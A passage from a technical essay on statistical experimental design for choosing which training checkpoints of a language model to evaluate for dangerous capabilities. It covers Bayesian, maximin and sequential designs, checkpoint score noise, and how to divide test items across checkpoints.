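| 1.5 logits | 2.4 | 72% | 78% | 62% |
| 3 logits | 5.6 | 28% | 53% | 59% |
| 4.5 logits | 13 | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| Geometric average, errors up to 3 logits | | 65% | 73% | 63% |

If every midpoint within 3 logits of the guess is equally likely, the three-point design is the best of these by the Bayesian criterion, but it loses 22% when the guess is right.

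*On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (Idais, 2026) found much smaller gains for logistic regression on the interval from 0 to 1, with the intercept and slope both guessed to be 3. When the prior allowed each to vary only between 2 and 4, the local design was more than 99.99% as efficient as the Bayesian one. When the prior allowed values from −2 to 8, the Bayesian design needed a third point, but the local design was still 93% as efficient. The difference from the table is mostly due to the setting. With both guesses at 3, the interval covers only 3 to 6 logits above the midpoint, so no design could place the tests very far apart, whereas the example run covers 12 logits. The paper also compared the local design with the best compromise, not with the best design for the true curve. Its results for narrow priors carry over more directly. A narrow prior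 leads to almost the same checkpoints as a single guess, so it gives no protection if it is centred in the wrong place.

In a stronger example from biology, Overstall, Woods and Parker (2015), in *Bayesian optimal design for ordinary differential equation models*, redesigned an experiment on how serine, an amino acid, crosses membranes in the human placenta. The differential equations that model this process have four unknown parameters. The experimenters had proposed using seven placentas with different starting concentrations and measuring each at eight times over ten minutes. To score each candidate design, Overstall, Woods and Parker drew parameter values from the prior, simulated the data those values would produce and assessed how well an analyst could recover them. The best design with two placentas beat the original with seven on all four measures they used.

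Choosing checkpoints is unlikely to bring savings like that. The experimenters' measurement times were already similar to the best ones, and the large differences were in the concentrations, which have no counterpart in a training run. Another of the team's examples is closer, because only the measurement times could be chosen. The design sets 15 times over 24 hours to measure a drug as it enters and leaves the body. The best schedules clustered near the expected peak at about two and a half hours and again near the end, and they clearly beat even spacing. But the prior put each parameter within a factor of about 1.6 of its central value, and a developer is likely to know much less about a new capability.

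### Protecting the worst case

A tester who doesn't trust any prior can give a range instead. A standardized maximin design maximizes the lowest D-efficiency over that range:

maximize over ξ the minimum over θ of [det M(ξ, θ) / det M(ξ*(θ), θ)]^(1/p),

where ξ*(θ) is the design that would be best if θ were known. In the table, the four-point design wins by this standard, because it never falls below 59% for errors of up to 3 logits.

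Maximin designs usually have more points than Bayesian ones. Braess and Dette (2007), in *On the number of support points of maximin and Bayesian optimal designs*, compared them on exponential decay with one unknown rate, for which the local design has a single point. For a rate between 1 and 10, the maximin design had two points and the Bayesian design one. For a rate between 1 and 200, the maximin design had six and the Bayesian design two, with 96% of the measurements at one of them. Braess and Dette proved that for many models, the number of points under either criterion grows without limit as the range widens, although the growth can be too slow for a computer search to show. Their Bayesian result covers a logistic curve with an unknown midpoint. This happens because a fixed number of points spread over a wider range must leave a wider gap somewhere, and if the true midpoint were inside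 that gap, the measurements would give almost no information.

Braess and Dette's lopsided Bayesian design used a prior that was uniform in the rate itself, so half of its probability fell between 100 and 200. A prior uniform in raw FLOP between 10^23 and 10^26 would likewise put 90% of its probability above 10^25, and the tests would cluster near the end of the run. For a training run, the prior should therefore be spread over the logarithm of compute.

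Atkinson and Woods object that a maximin design is often close to a mixture of the local designs for the edges of the range. If those edges are improbable, the design loses efficiency on every likely curve to protect against unlikely ones. The tester therefore still has to choose the range, and that choice matters as much as the choice of a prior would. Maximin designs are also hard to compute and may have many points with tiny weights, which is awkward when each point is a checkpoint that needs its own elicitation.

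### Testing, refitting and choosing again

A sequential design uses part of the budget to improve the guess about the curve, then chooses the next points based on the improved guess. The procedure in Atkinson and Woods starts with a guess or a prior, runs one or a few trials of the design that is optimal for it, and refits the curve. It repeats these steps until the estimate is accurate enough or the budget runs out.

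Suppose the tester in the example uses a quarter of the questions at the two wrong checkpoints, learns the true curve from them, and uses the rest at the right ones. The overall efficiency is 91%, compared with 28% for staying with the first guess. If half the questions go to the first round, the efficiency is 78%.

Those figures assume that the first round reveals the curve, which it may not. If the capability arrives 3 logits late and the tester asks 50 questions at each of the first two checkpoints, where the true scores are 1% and 19%, there is a 59% chance that the model answers nothing correctly at the earlier one. The best-fitting curve is then infinitely steep, because making a curve through the second score steeper always brings it slightly closer to the zero score at the first. The fitted midpoint moves to the second checkpoint, although the real one is at 2.3 times as much compute,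 and the next round of tests would all be in the wrong place. Keeping a prior on the slope during the refit prevents this. *Optimal one and two-stage designs for the logistic regression model* finds that standard one-stage designs are too sensitive to wrong guesses to be satisfactory in practice, and develops a procedure of this sort that uses Bayesian design and estimation in the first stage.

An ordinary sequential design chooses its first points as if there would be no second round. *Robust multi-stage model-based design of optimal experiments for nonlinear estimation* (Gottu Mukkula, Mateáš and colleagues, 2020) proposes a two-stage method that accounts for the second round. The method lists several possible sets of parameter values, called scenarios. It seeks one set of first-round measurements that suits every scenario, lets the second-round measurements differ between scenarios, and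 minimizes the average variance over both rounds.

The team compared five methods on models from process engineering and biology, using the A-criterion. The simplest model has one unknown rate, which could be up to 50% above or below the guess, and a budget of two measurements. The hardest model describes how fast bacteria grow at different temperatures. It has four unknown parameters and a budget of six measurements, four of them in the first round. The table gives the loss of precision compared with a design based on the true parameter values, scaled so that the single-guess design has a loss of 100.

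| Method | One unknown rate, average loss | Bacterial growth, loss in one case |
|---|---|---|
| Single guess | 100 | 100 |
| Sequential | 46 | 29 |
| Min-max | 159 | 22 |
| Average over scenarios | 81 | 24 |
| Two-stage | 38 | 15 |

The min-max method did worse than a single guess on the first model because it was not standardized. It minimized the largest variance, which always occurs at the fastest rate because fast decay is the hardest to measure, and this reduced precision at all other rates. The method did well on bacterial growth, but Gottu Mukkula and colleagues attributed this to the particular true values they had chosen.

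The sequential and two-stage figures are optimistic because the simulations assumed that refitting after the first round gave the exact parameters. Four noisy measurements of a four-parameter curve would not do that. On the first model, the two-stage method without any refit did about as well as averaging over scenarios. Its advantage over the plain sequential method on that model was also modest, at 38 against 46, so most of the benefit came from having a second round.

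Each extra round adds time. If a full evaluation takes a month, three rounds take three months, while a Bayesian or maximin design lets separate teams evaluate all the checkpoints at once. Computing time is less of a concern. The two-stage search was by far the slowest on the bacterial model, where it considered 81 scenarios, but a search among a hundred saved checkpoints should take little time compared with a single dangerous-capability evaluation.

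### Going back along a training run

In simulations by Atanga and colleagues, each sample had to be taken later than the last. After three initial samples, the algorithm repeatedly chose one day from the next ten and updated its estimates. All three criteria recovered the curve when the population grew quickly, but none did when it grew slowly, although each had succeeded when all ten samples could be placed across the season together. With ten samples and a ten-day window, the schedule reaches the end of a hundred-day season only if the algorithm keeps choosing days near the end of the window, which may be why this approach failed on a population that levels off late.

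Once training is over, a developer with saved checkpoints doesn't have to choose every measurement point in advance. If the first checkpoint tested scores 81%, the developer can then test an earlier one, which hasn't changed since it was saved. A biologist can't go back and sample last month's population, so sequential design, which uses earlier results to choose the next measurement, works better here than in most of the fields that developed it. If the score jumps between two checkpoints, the developer can keep halving the interval between them to locate the jump.

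Engineers can go back and evaluate an earlier checkpoint only if they saved it. In the example run, saving 100 checkpoints at equal intervals leaves none from before 10^24 FLOP. If the true midpoint is at 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, the earliest saved model already scores 73%, and the best pair of saved checkpoints, at 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP, has an efficiency of only 42%. Saving five more copies of a 100-billion-parameter model during the first hundredth of the run would take only about a terabyte of storage and would let engineers test the early part of the curve.

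A developer who refits the curve during training may find that the most informative checkpoint won't exist for another three weeks. Errors in either direction left 28% efficiency in the calculation above, but here their consequences are very different. If the capability appears later than expected, the first tests return scores near zero, and the developer has wasted some effort but can schedule more tests. If it appears earlier, the first score is 81%, and the model has already had the ability for some time.

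### Where a prior could come from

Smaller models are the most obvious source of an early estimate of the curve. A developer usually trains several before a large run and can test them with little compute. But they may not have reached the part of the curve where scores rise. Suppose the largest of them stops at 10^23 FLOP and scores 2%. If the slope is 4 logits per tenfold increase in compute, the midpoint is near 10^24 FLOP. If the slope is 8, the midpoint is near 3 × 10^23, and a score near the floor gives very little information about the slope. Models trained with equal compute can also differ in ability, because one may be small and trained on many tokens while another is large and trained on few.

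Checkpoints from the previous generation of models, if they still exist, have the advantage of covering the rise in capability. But developers change the data and the training method between generations. If the new recipe reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, the midpoint comes 1.9 logits sooner, and a two-point design based on the old curve falls to 59% efficiency. Anthropic's effective compute was an attempt to put models with different training efficiency on a common scale, and it could correct the prior if the developer had a good estimate of the efficiency gain. Testers may also have become better at eliciting abilities since the last round, in which case the old scores are too low and the old midpoint is too late.

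Quick proxy scores, such as held-out loss or a short automated quiz, can be computed for every checkpoint of the current run, so they don't require comparisons between model generations. They can show that something has begun to change while the full evaluation is still being prepared, but they don't directly show how far the full evaluation lags behind them. A model may reach the maximum score on a short quiz long before it can complete the corresponding agent task, and the lag may be different for the next model. Loss can also fail to reflect differences in accuracy, as with the web-search agents described earlier, which had nearly identical loss curves but different accuracy curves.

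Since the three sources have different weaknesses, a sensible prior would give some weight to each instead of averaging them into one confident guess. If their midpoints are spread over a factor of ten, the true midpoint may be 2 logits to either side of the centre. The three-point design in the table would keep at least 73% efficiency over that range, while the local design could fall to 56%. During live monitoring, the prior should extend further toward lower compute, because better training methods and better elicitation both let a new model reach a given score with less compute than the old records suggest.

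## How noisy are checkpoint scores, and how should the budget be split?

Repeating a test on the same checkpoint removes only part of the error in its score, and checkpoints tested on the same questions tend to err in the same direction. The designs described so far leave out both effects. They model each score as the true curve plus independent noise, so that repeating a test always brings the average closer to the truth. To split a budget between test items and checkpoints, a tester needs at least a rough idea of how large each kind of error is.

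### Where the error comes from

A checkpoint's score depends partly on which items are tested, because the selection may be easier or harder than the larger pool it represents. The score also varies between attempts, because a language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. With n items and one attempt at each, the two effects together give the average score a variance of P(1 − P)/n, where P is the expected score. When P is 50%, the standard error is 5 points with 100 items and 1.6 points with 1,000.

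Further attempts at the same items reduce only the randomness in the answers. With j attempts per item, the variance is

[variance of the Pᵢ + (average of Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)) / j] / n.

If the Pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first term is 1/12 and the average in the second is 1/6. Making four attempts at each item instead of one then halves the variance, while using four times as many items would quarter it. Repeated attempts therefore make sense mainly when the developer has run out of items, which can easily happen with long agent tasks.

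Training also adds error, because each new batch changes the weights and shifts the score from one checkpoint to the next, even when the underlying ability hardly changes. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, examined the last 30 checkpoints of models with one billion parameters. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 points. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, that range would imply a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The choice of questions adds more error on this test, because 1,172 questions give a standard error of about 1.4 points at a score of 40%.

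A grammar test shows the opposite pattern. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) studied whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, helps a model that then trains on ordinary text. One of their tests, BLiMP, checks whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair that differs in one feature. In one comparison between 500-million-parameter models, the model with the warm-up led by 2.93 points at the final checkpoint. Averaged over six checkpoints from the second half of training, it trailed by 0.28 points and led at only two of the six.

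These figures are differences between two runs, so they include the noise from both. The difference had a standard deviation of 2.02 points across the six checkpoints, or about 1.4 points per run if the two runs varied independently. BLiMP has 67,000 sentence pairs, and a simple binomial calculation gives an item-sampling error of only about 0.15 points. Averaging over more checkpoints therefore reduced the noise far more than adding sentence pairs would have. The averaged difference still has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so it doesn't show that the warm-up did harm. The final checkpoint also came after a planned cut in the learning rate, which may have shifted its score systematically.

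Yamaguchi and colleagues made this comparison for 12 combinations of model size and training data. On BLiMP, the final checkpoint and the six-checkpoint average gave opposite signs for the effect in six of the 12. For the average of ten other tests, the signs always matched. Averaging across tests gives a steadier score because the noise in different tests partly cancels, but this doesn't help a safety team that wants to know about one dangerous ability.

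Averaging scores from neighbouring checkpoints is the direct way to reduce noise, but how much it helps varies. Heineman and colleagues checked how often small models correctly predict which of two training datasets will produce the better large model. Averaging over the last few checkpoints raised the success rate from 68.9% to 71.3% for a combined score on 30 tasks, but made almost no difference for several individual tasks.

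Measuring the noise also requires several checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues resampled 30 checkpoints of a larger model and found that five were enough for a rough estimate of the standard deviation on almost every benchmark, and that 20 came within 20% of the 30-checkpoint value on 34 of 39. The second result overstates the accuracy of using 20 checkpoints, because those 20 were among the 30. With independent, normally distributed scores, an estimate from 20 checkpoints has only about a 78% chance of being within 20% of the true value.

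The last error comes from using the same items at every checkpoint. If those items are harder than is typical of their kind, every score is too low and the fitted midpoint comes too late. Suppose the midpoints of individual items have a standard deviation of half a unit of x, the base-10 logarithm of compute. The midpoint of a 100-item test then has a standard error of about 0.05 units, or 12% in compute, however many checkpoints the developer tests. This error matters only if the items stand for a larger pool, and not if the developer has defined its danger threshold as a score on these exact items, because their difficulty is then part of the definition.

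Testing checkpoints on the same items also helps when comparing two of them, because much of the error cancels. A rise between them may therefore be real even if their separate standard errors suggest it is noise.

### How many items per checkpoint?

Write σ for the standard deviation of the wobble, on a scale where a perfect score is 1. Leaving shared errors aside for now, one checkpoint's score has variance

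P(1 − P)/n + σ².

More items reduce the first term but not the second. Let c be the fixed cost of testing a checkpoint, mostly elicitation and setup, and let q be the cost of one item. A checkpoint tested on n items costs c + nq, so a fixed budget pays for a number of checkpoints proportional to 1/(c + nq). The precision of the whole exercise is proportional to the number of checkpoints divided by the variance of each score. The best n therefore minimizes

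[P(1 − P)/n + σ²] × (c + nq).

Multiplying this out gives four terms, of which only two depend on n. One is cP(1 − P)/n, which falls as n grows, and the other is σ²qn, which rises. Their product doesn't depend on n, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

n = [√(P(1 − P)) / σ] × √(c/q).

For a score of 50%, a wobble of 2 points and a fixed cost equal to that of 100 items, the first factor is 0.5/0.02 = 25 and the second is √100 = 10, so the best n is 250. The table compares this with other choices for a budget equal to the cost of 3,500 items.

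| Items per checkpoint | Standard error of one score | Checkpoints the budget covers | Relative cost of the same overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.3 points | 23 | 165% |
| 125 | 4.9 points | 16 | 110% |
| 250 | 3.7 points | 10 | 100% |
| 500 | 3.0 points | 6 | 110% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 3 | 146% |

Halving or doubling the number of items from the optimum raises the variance by only 10% for the same budget, so a rough guess at σ is good enough. A team can check an existing plan by comparing two ratios that are equal at the optimum: item costs to fixed costs, and item variance to wobble variance. Here both are 2.5. A team that spends most of its money on items when most of its error comes from wobble would do better to test more checkpoints with fewer items each.

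For ARC Challenge, where the wobble is smaller, at about 0.4 points, the same calculation gives 1,250 items. A developer with 50 agent tasks has far fewer than either figure and should run all of them. Wobble adds little to the error on a test this short. At a score of 50%, the item-sampling error is 7 points, and a wobble of 2 points raises the total only to about 7.3.

The number of items to use near the floor depends on how large the wobble is there. If it stays at 2 points for a checkpoint that scores 1%, the formula gives only 50 items, and the checkpoint would probably get them all wrong, as in the earlier example of a capability that arrives late. But a true score of 1% can't fall by 2 points, so it seems more plausible that wobble shifts ability by a constant number of logits. Two points at the midpoint correspond to 0.08 logits, and the same shift at a score of 1% changes the score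 by only 0.08 points. The formula then gives about 1,260 items. A developer looking for the first signs of a rare ability should probably plan for the larger number, because a 50-item test could easily miss those signs.

Wobble also changes the advice to repeat the four D-optimal points when there is budget to spare. Repeated tests of the same saved weights all contain the same wobble, so the tester should instead choose several checkpoints close to each of the four positions. In the example run, where the slope is 4 logits per tenfold increase in compute, 5% more compute raises the score by only 0.085 logits. Near the 26% point, that is 1.6 percentage points, and choosing neighbours on both sides of the target nearly cancels the difference. Each neighbour needs its own elicitation, which the formula includes in c.

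### Errors that carry over between checkpoints

Shared items create a particular pattern of correlation. Take an idealized test in which each item has a sharp threshold, so that a checkpoint answers it correctly once the model is able enough and every later checkpoint does too. For two checkpoints with expected scores P₁ < P₂, the covariance of the scores is P₁(1 − P₂)/n. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of

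√[P₁(1 − P₂) / (P₂(1 − P₁))].

On a logistic curve from 0 to 1, the correlation between two checkpoints' item-sampling errors equals e^(−d/2), where d is the difference between their scores in logits. The correlation is 0.82 for checkpoints that score 45% and 55%, and 0.35 for checkpoints that score 26% and 74%. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their item-sampling error because they pass and fail nearly the same items. On real tests, random answers and wobble weaken the correlation.

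Correlation that fades with distance is the case that Qi and Baker (2025), in *Optimal experimental design for parameter estimation in the presence of observation noise*, analysed for biological growth. Their model is a population C that grows according to

dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K).

An experimenter has to estimate three parameters of a logistic curve with its floor fixed at zero, using measurements between times 0 and 80. The parameters are the growth rate r = 0.2, the carrying capacity K = 50 and the initial population C₀ = 4.5. The curve starts at 9% of K, passes the midpoint at about time 11.6 and reaches 99.7% of K by time 40. It resembles a capability that appears early in a training run and then plateaus.

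Qi and Baker chose measurement times in two ways. The first maximizes the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, as in a locally D-optimal design, with the true parameter values as the guess. The second uses Sobol' indices, which need only a range for each parameter, here 30% either side of the true value. They calculate a parameter's total-effect index at a given time by varying that parameter while holding the others fixed, and finding the variance of the predicted population. The index is the average of this variance over the possible values of the other parameters, divided by the total variance when all the parameters vary. A value near 1 means the parameter accounts for nearly all the variation at that time. They then build a matrix from products of the indices, in the same form as the information matrix, and maximize its determinant.

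The two criteria chose very similar times. The Sobol' version took much more computation, which limited the search to times on a grid two units apart. It may also suit capability curves less well than this example. The Sobol' index is a share of the total variance, so it can be large at a time when the predicted score barely varies. Near the floor of a capability curve, for instance, the midpoint could account for almost all of the variance even though that variance is too small to measure.

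With independent noise, the best times fell into three groups. Two were in the first 20 time units, which help estimate C₀ and r, and the third was near the end, where the population has reached K. Qi and Baker compared five optimized observations with five evenly spaced ones, using noise with a standard deviation of 3. The optimized set gave usable estimates of all three parameters, but the even set could not determine r or C₀ accurately. The even observations came at times 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, so three of the five were on the plateau.

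More observations on an even grid don't always help. Going from five to seven widened the confidence interval for the growth rate r, because the new grid had no observation near time 20, where observations are most informative about r.

For correlated noise, Qi and Baker used an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random drift that tends to return to zero. Errors separated by time Δ have a correlation of e^(−φΔ). In the main results φ is 0.02, so errors 20 time units apart still have a correlation of 0.67. The best schedule changed a great deal, with most observations now spread evenly over the first half of the experiment, up to about time 40, and a single one at or near the end. Two observations close together share most of their error, so the second adds little information. As the correlation weakened, more observations moved to the end.

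Although correlated noise was worse in some respects, five evenly spaced observations were now enough to estimate all three parameters. The optimized times still gave more precise estimates. An error that raises all the measurements together distorts the estimated ceiling but leaves most of the measured growth between them unchanged.

This also explains why, in simulations with 11 evenly spaced observations, wrongly assuming independent noise made the confidence interval for K too narrow and the intervals for r and C₀ too wide. The size of the error for K can be checked using the last six observations, from time 40 to time 80, which are on the plateau. Adjacent ones have a correlation of 0.85. The standard error of their average would be 0.41 times that of one observation if the errors were independent, but it is 0.87 times with the correlation included. An interval based on that average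 should therefore be about twice as wide as it would be under independence.

In the idealized test, the correlation from shared items is e^(−0.5d), which fades about five times faster along the curve than the e^(−0.1d) implied by φ = 0.02 on Qi and Baker's curve. Qi and Baker found similar effects on the confidence intervals at φ = 0.1, which matches the shared-item case. Scores of 90%, 91% and 90% at three late checkpoints therefore justify less confidence about the ceiling for the wider pool of questions than the same scores from three independent tests would.

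If the pool is large, the tester can weaken the correlation by giving each checkpoint different items. Four checkpoints with 250 items each could then cover a pool of 1,000 and give a better estimate of the midpoint for the whole pool. However, this makes the comparison between any two checkpoints less precise, so shared items are still better for detecting a rise.

### One run tested many times

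Educational psychologists have a similar problem when they test the same people repeatedly, because scores improve with practice and then level off. Freise, Holling and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal Design for Estimating the Mean Ability over Time*, worked out how to divide a fixed number of items among a fixed set of test sessions. In their model, a person's result on an item is the sum of the population's average ability at that session, a random deviation for that person and session, and the error of the individual answer. The deviations (random effects) may be correlated between one person's sessions.

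If the sessions' average abilities can take any values, the covariance matrix of their estimates is

(1/N) × (item error + random effects),

where N is the number of people. The item error shrinks as the tests get longer, but the random effects do not. Even infinitely long tests leave an error equal to the covariance of the random effects divided by N, and only more people can reduce it.

A training run corresponds to one person, so N is 1. How much this matters depends on the developer's goal. If the developer is monitoring this particular run, its departure from the average run is part of the curve to be measured, and only short-term fluctuations count as error. If the developer wants to predict the next run with the same recipe, the whole departure is error, and testing one run more thoroughly won't remove it.

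Yamaguchi and colleagues measured variation between runs by training a three-billion-parameter model three times with different random seeds and averaging six checkpoints from each run. On ten tests, the standard deviation between runs was between 0.2 and 1.0 points. Three runs give only a crude estimate, but on a test with a few dozen tasks, item-sampling error would hide differences this small. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, half with different initial weights and half with the data in a different order. The benchmarks that varied most between late checkpoints also varied most between runs (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Variation within one run can therefore indicate which tests would be unreliable guides to the next run.

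Random effects also change the best division of items. Freise and colleagues measure the importance of these effects by multiplying the total number of items by the variance of the random effects and dividing by the error variance of one item. When this ratio is small, the best design puts nearly all the items into as few sessions as the curve has parameters. As the ratio grows, the best design spreads the items over all the sessions, because a longer test can't correct a deviation that affects the whole session.

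Their simplest case is a straight line measured at three sessions with uncorrelated deviations. If the ratio is below 0.83, the best design puts half the items at each end and none in the middle. The earlier example of ten checkpoints with 250 items each has a ratio of 2,500 × 0.0004/0.25 = 4. At that ratio, their equation puts 41% of the items at each end and 18% in the middle. A wobble of 2 points is therefore enough to justify a middle test, which the classical design would leave out. The middle test also helps check the assumed shape, as the extra test at the midpoint of a logistic curve does.

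Freise and colleagues calculated designs for curves that level off, using seven sessions and 100 items. Dividing the items evenly kept at least 79% efficiency for a four-parameter logistic curve and at least 72% for an exponential one. The sessions in these calculations cover the rise fairly well, so the result supports an even split only if the developer's checkpoints also cover the rise.

### Matching the items to the checkpoint

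The calculations so far treat items as interchangeable, but an item gives little information if the model nearly always fails or passes it. This applies to most items on a hard test early in training, and to the easy ones near the end. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from computerized school exams, choosing each item based on the model's answers so far.

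The method relies on item response theory, which places models and items on a common scale of ability. The chance of a correct answer is a logistic function of

discrimination × (ability − difficulty).

An item's discrimination is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The item's Fisher information about a model's ability is the discrimination squared times P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly, so it is highest when P is 50%. With a discrimination of 1, a hundred items at P = 50% measure ability with a standard error of 0.2 logits. At P = 1%, a hundred items give a standard error of about 1 logit, and it would take about 2,500 to bring that down to 0.2.

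Hofmann and colleagues estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the items in six benchmarks from the results of 102 earlier models. They then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from the training run of each of six other models. Every test begins with the same item. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the checkpoint's ability and selects the unused item that is most informative at that level, until it uses up the budget.

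The table compares this with two simpler methods that use random items. One reports accuracy, and the other converts the answers into an ability estimate. Variation is the sum of the absolute changes between successive checkpoints, divided by the overall change during the run, so a steady rise would give about 1. Rank error measures how badly a result on one benchmark predicts a model's rank on another benchmark of the same ability.

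| Items per benchmark | Measure | Random items, accuracy | Random items, ability | Adaptive items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Variation | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 100 | Variation | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | Variation | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| 10 | Rank error | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 100 | Rank error | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | Rank error | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With 100 items, the adaptive method reduced variation by more than two-thirds. Nearly all of this came from the choice of items, since the ability scale alone lowered variation only from 19.8 to 17.8. The ability scale had a larger effect on the rank error. With 500 items, adaptive selection barely reduced the rank error further, but it still made the curves much smoother. The rank error is more convincing evidence of accuracy than smoothness, because neighbouring checkpoints get many of the same items and share their errors, which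 can make an inaccurate curve look smooth.

The adaptive tests also mostly avoided mislabelled questions. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01. Mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination, so the program rarely picks them.

The tester can also stop once the estimate is precise enough. In one run, Hofmann and colleagues ended each test when the standard error fell below the typical gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. This took about 20 items at the start of training and more than 80 midway through. This kind of rule can be used with the allocation formula, which sets how much precision to aim for at each checkpoint. If the wobble is 0.08 logits and the cost ratio is 100, the best n is still 250 for well-matched items with a discrimination of 1,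 but falls to 125 if their discrimination is 2.

Calibration is the main obstacle for dangerous-capability tests, because a developer is unlikely to have results from a hundred earlier models on a private set of agent tasks. The method also loses resolution at the frontier, because the fitted model assigns the same maximum difficulty to every item that no earlier model solved. A new model that is stronger than all of them soon reaches these items, and the difficulty estimates no longer separate slightly harder tasks from far harder ones. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the item model regularly with newer results. A developer could begin with a cruder version by sorting its tasks into a few difficulty levels and giving most of the attempts to the level that a checkpoint solves about half the time.

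## Has optimal design been tried on language models?

Several teams have applied optimal design to language models, for example to choose which released models to test, which small models to train, or which prompts to label. No published study seems to have used it to choose which checkpoints of a single training run to test for dangerous capabilities, though developers may have done so privately.

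The two labelling studies are the furthest from the checkpoint problem, because neither involves a growth curve. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses D-optimality to choose which conversations to show to which human teachers, whose preferences train the model. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) chooses how often to sample each prompt for labelling, so that a developer can decide on a model update with as few labels as possible.

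### Which released models to test

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, come much closer. They choose which models to test under a fixed budget to fit an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against the logarithm of pretraining compute.

Many groups fine-tune the same base model, with very different results, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the score that 98% of the models at each compute level stay below. This is roughly the best score anyone gets with that much compute. They call it a capability boundary and model it with a four-parameter logistic curve. The fitting procedure penalizes a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up towards the highest scores.

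The data came mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, and covered six benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods, fitted a curve to each of the first three and checked it against models from the next. A perfect curve would have 98% of the newer models below it. The actual share differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points for the logistic curve, 2.4 for a more flexible curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. The logistic shape suits these data, although a flat line does not do much worse.

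The curve moved most on MATH Lvl 5, a set of hard competition problems, where newer models kept scoring above the old boundary. In a separate fit based on model size and release date, the boundary for 13-billion-parameter models rises from 3% for the earliest models to 94% for the latest. A developer whose prior for this ability came from an earlier generation would have expected it to appear much later than it did. Among frontier models, scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but not on MATH Lvl 5.

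To choose a set S of models to test, Zhang and colleagues assume that testing a model costs an amount cᵢ proportional to its number of parameters. They cap the total at a chosen percentage α of the cost of testing every model in the period:

sum of cᵢ over S ≤ (α/100) × (cost of testing all the models).

The information matrix has the same form as before, with f(x) for the gradient of the curve at log compute x and the same noise assumed for every model:

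M(S) = sum of f(xᵢ)f(xᵢ)ᵀ over S.

A tiny constant added to the diagonal ensures that the matrix has an inverse. The criterion is I-optimality, plus an extra term for balance. The method divides the compute axis into bins, writes x_b for the midpoint of bin b and n_b for the number of chosen models in it, and maximizes

Φ(S) = −(average over bins of f(x_b)ᵀM(S)⁻¹f(x_b)) + λ × (sum over bins of ln(n_b + ε)).

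Here ε is a small positive number, and λ sets how much balance matters. With λ = 0, this is ordinary I-optimality.

The balance term gives a large reward for the first model in an empty bin and much smaller ones for later models. If ε is 0.01, the first model adds 4.6 to the sum, the second 0.69 and the tenth 0.11. The term mainly guards against a wrong curve, because I-optimality alone can put nearly all its tests at a few compute levels. It also offsets the design's preference for models that use little of the budget. Without it, those models could use up the budget before the design reached the high-compute end of the range.

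A boundary at the 98th percentile is also hard to see without many models in each bin, because ten models picked at random from a bin have only an 18% chance of including one from the top 2%. The information matrix can't help find the best models, because the criterion gives the same value to all models with the same compute, size and bin. In the last period, for example, 197 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B all get the same value.

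Searching all possible sets would take too long, so the algorithm starts with up to four models: the ones with the least and most compute, and up to two near the guessed midpoint. This is close to the D-optimal design for four unknown parameters. After an initial fit, the algorithm repeatedly adds the model with the greatest gain in Φ per unit of budget until none is left. Swapping models in and out afterwards brought only modest improvements.

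With about 20% of the full budget, the method predicted the next period's scores nearly as well as a fit to all the data. On GPQA and MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about stories, 5% was enough. Error fell quickly as the budget grew, then levelled off between 20% and 50%.

These savings are less impressive than they sound, because 20% of the budget can cover far more than 20% of the models. Zhang and colleagues list 1,115 models in the last period that come from commonly used base models. Measured by parameter count, testing the 339 models with three billion parameters or fewer would take only about 6% of the budget needed to test them all. Using 20% of that budget on the smallest models first would cover about 45% of the list. The algorithm doesn't strictly choose the smallest models first, but it does favour small ones. Zhang and colleagues also plot the error of their design without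 showing a random selection with the same budget, so it is unclear how much of the saving comes from the design and how much from having more models than the curve needs.

All of this concerns choosing among many released models, and a single training run differs in ways that affect the design. Its checkpoints all have the same number of parameters, so the cost constraint reduces to a limit on the number of tests. Each checkpoint has its own amount of compute, so there are no large groups of equivalent candidates. The curve also describes one model's progress rather than the upper boundary of scores across many models. Zhang and colleagues found that base models often scored lower than others that had used less compute, even where the boundary for fine-tuned models rose steadily. A smooth boundary therefore doesn't imply a smooth curve for any one model.

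### Which training runs to pay for

A developer planning a large model must make a more expensive choice about which small models to train. It uses their results to fit a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to quantities such as model size and the amount of data, and then forecasts the loss of the large run. The developer has to pay for the training behind every point used in the fit.

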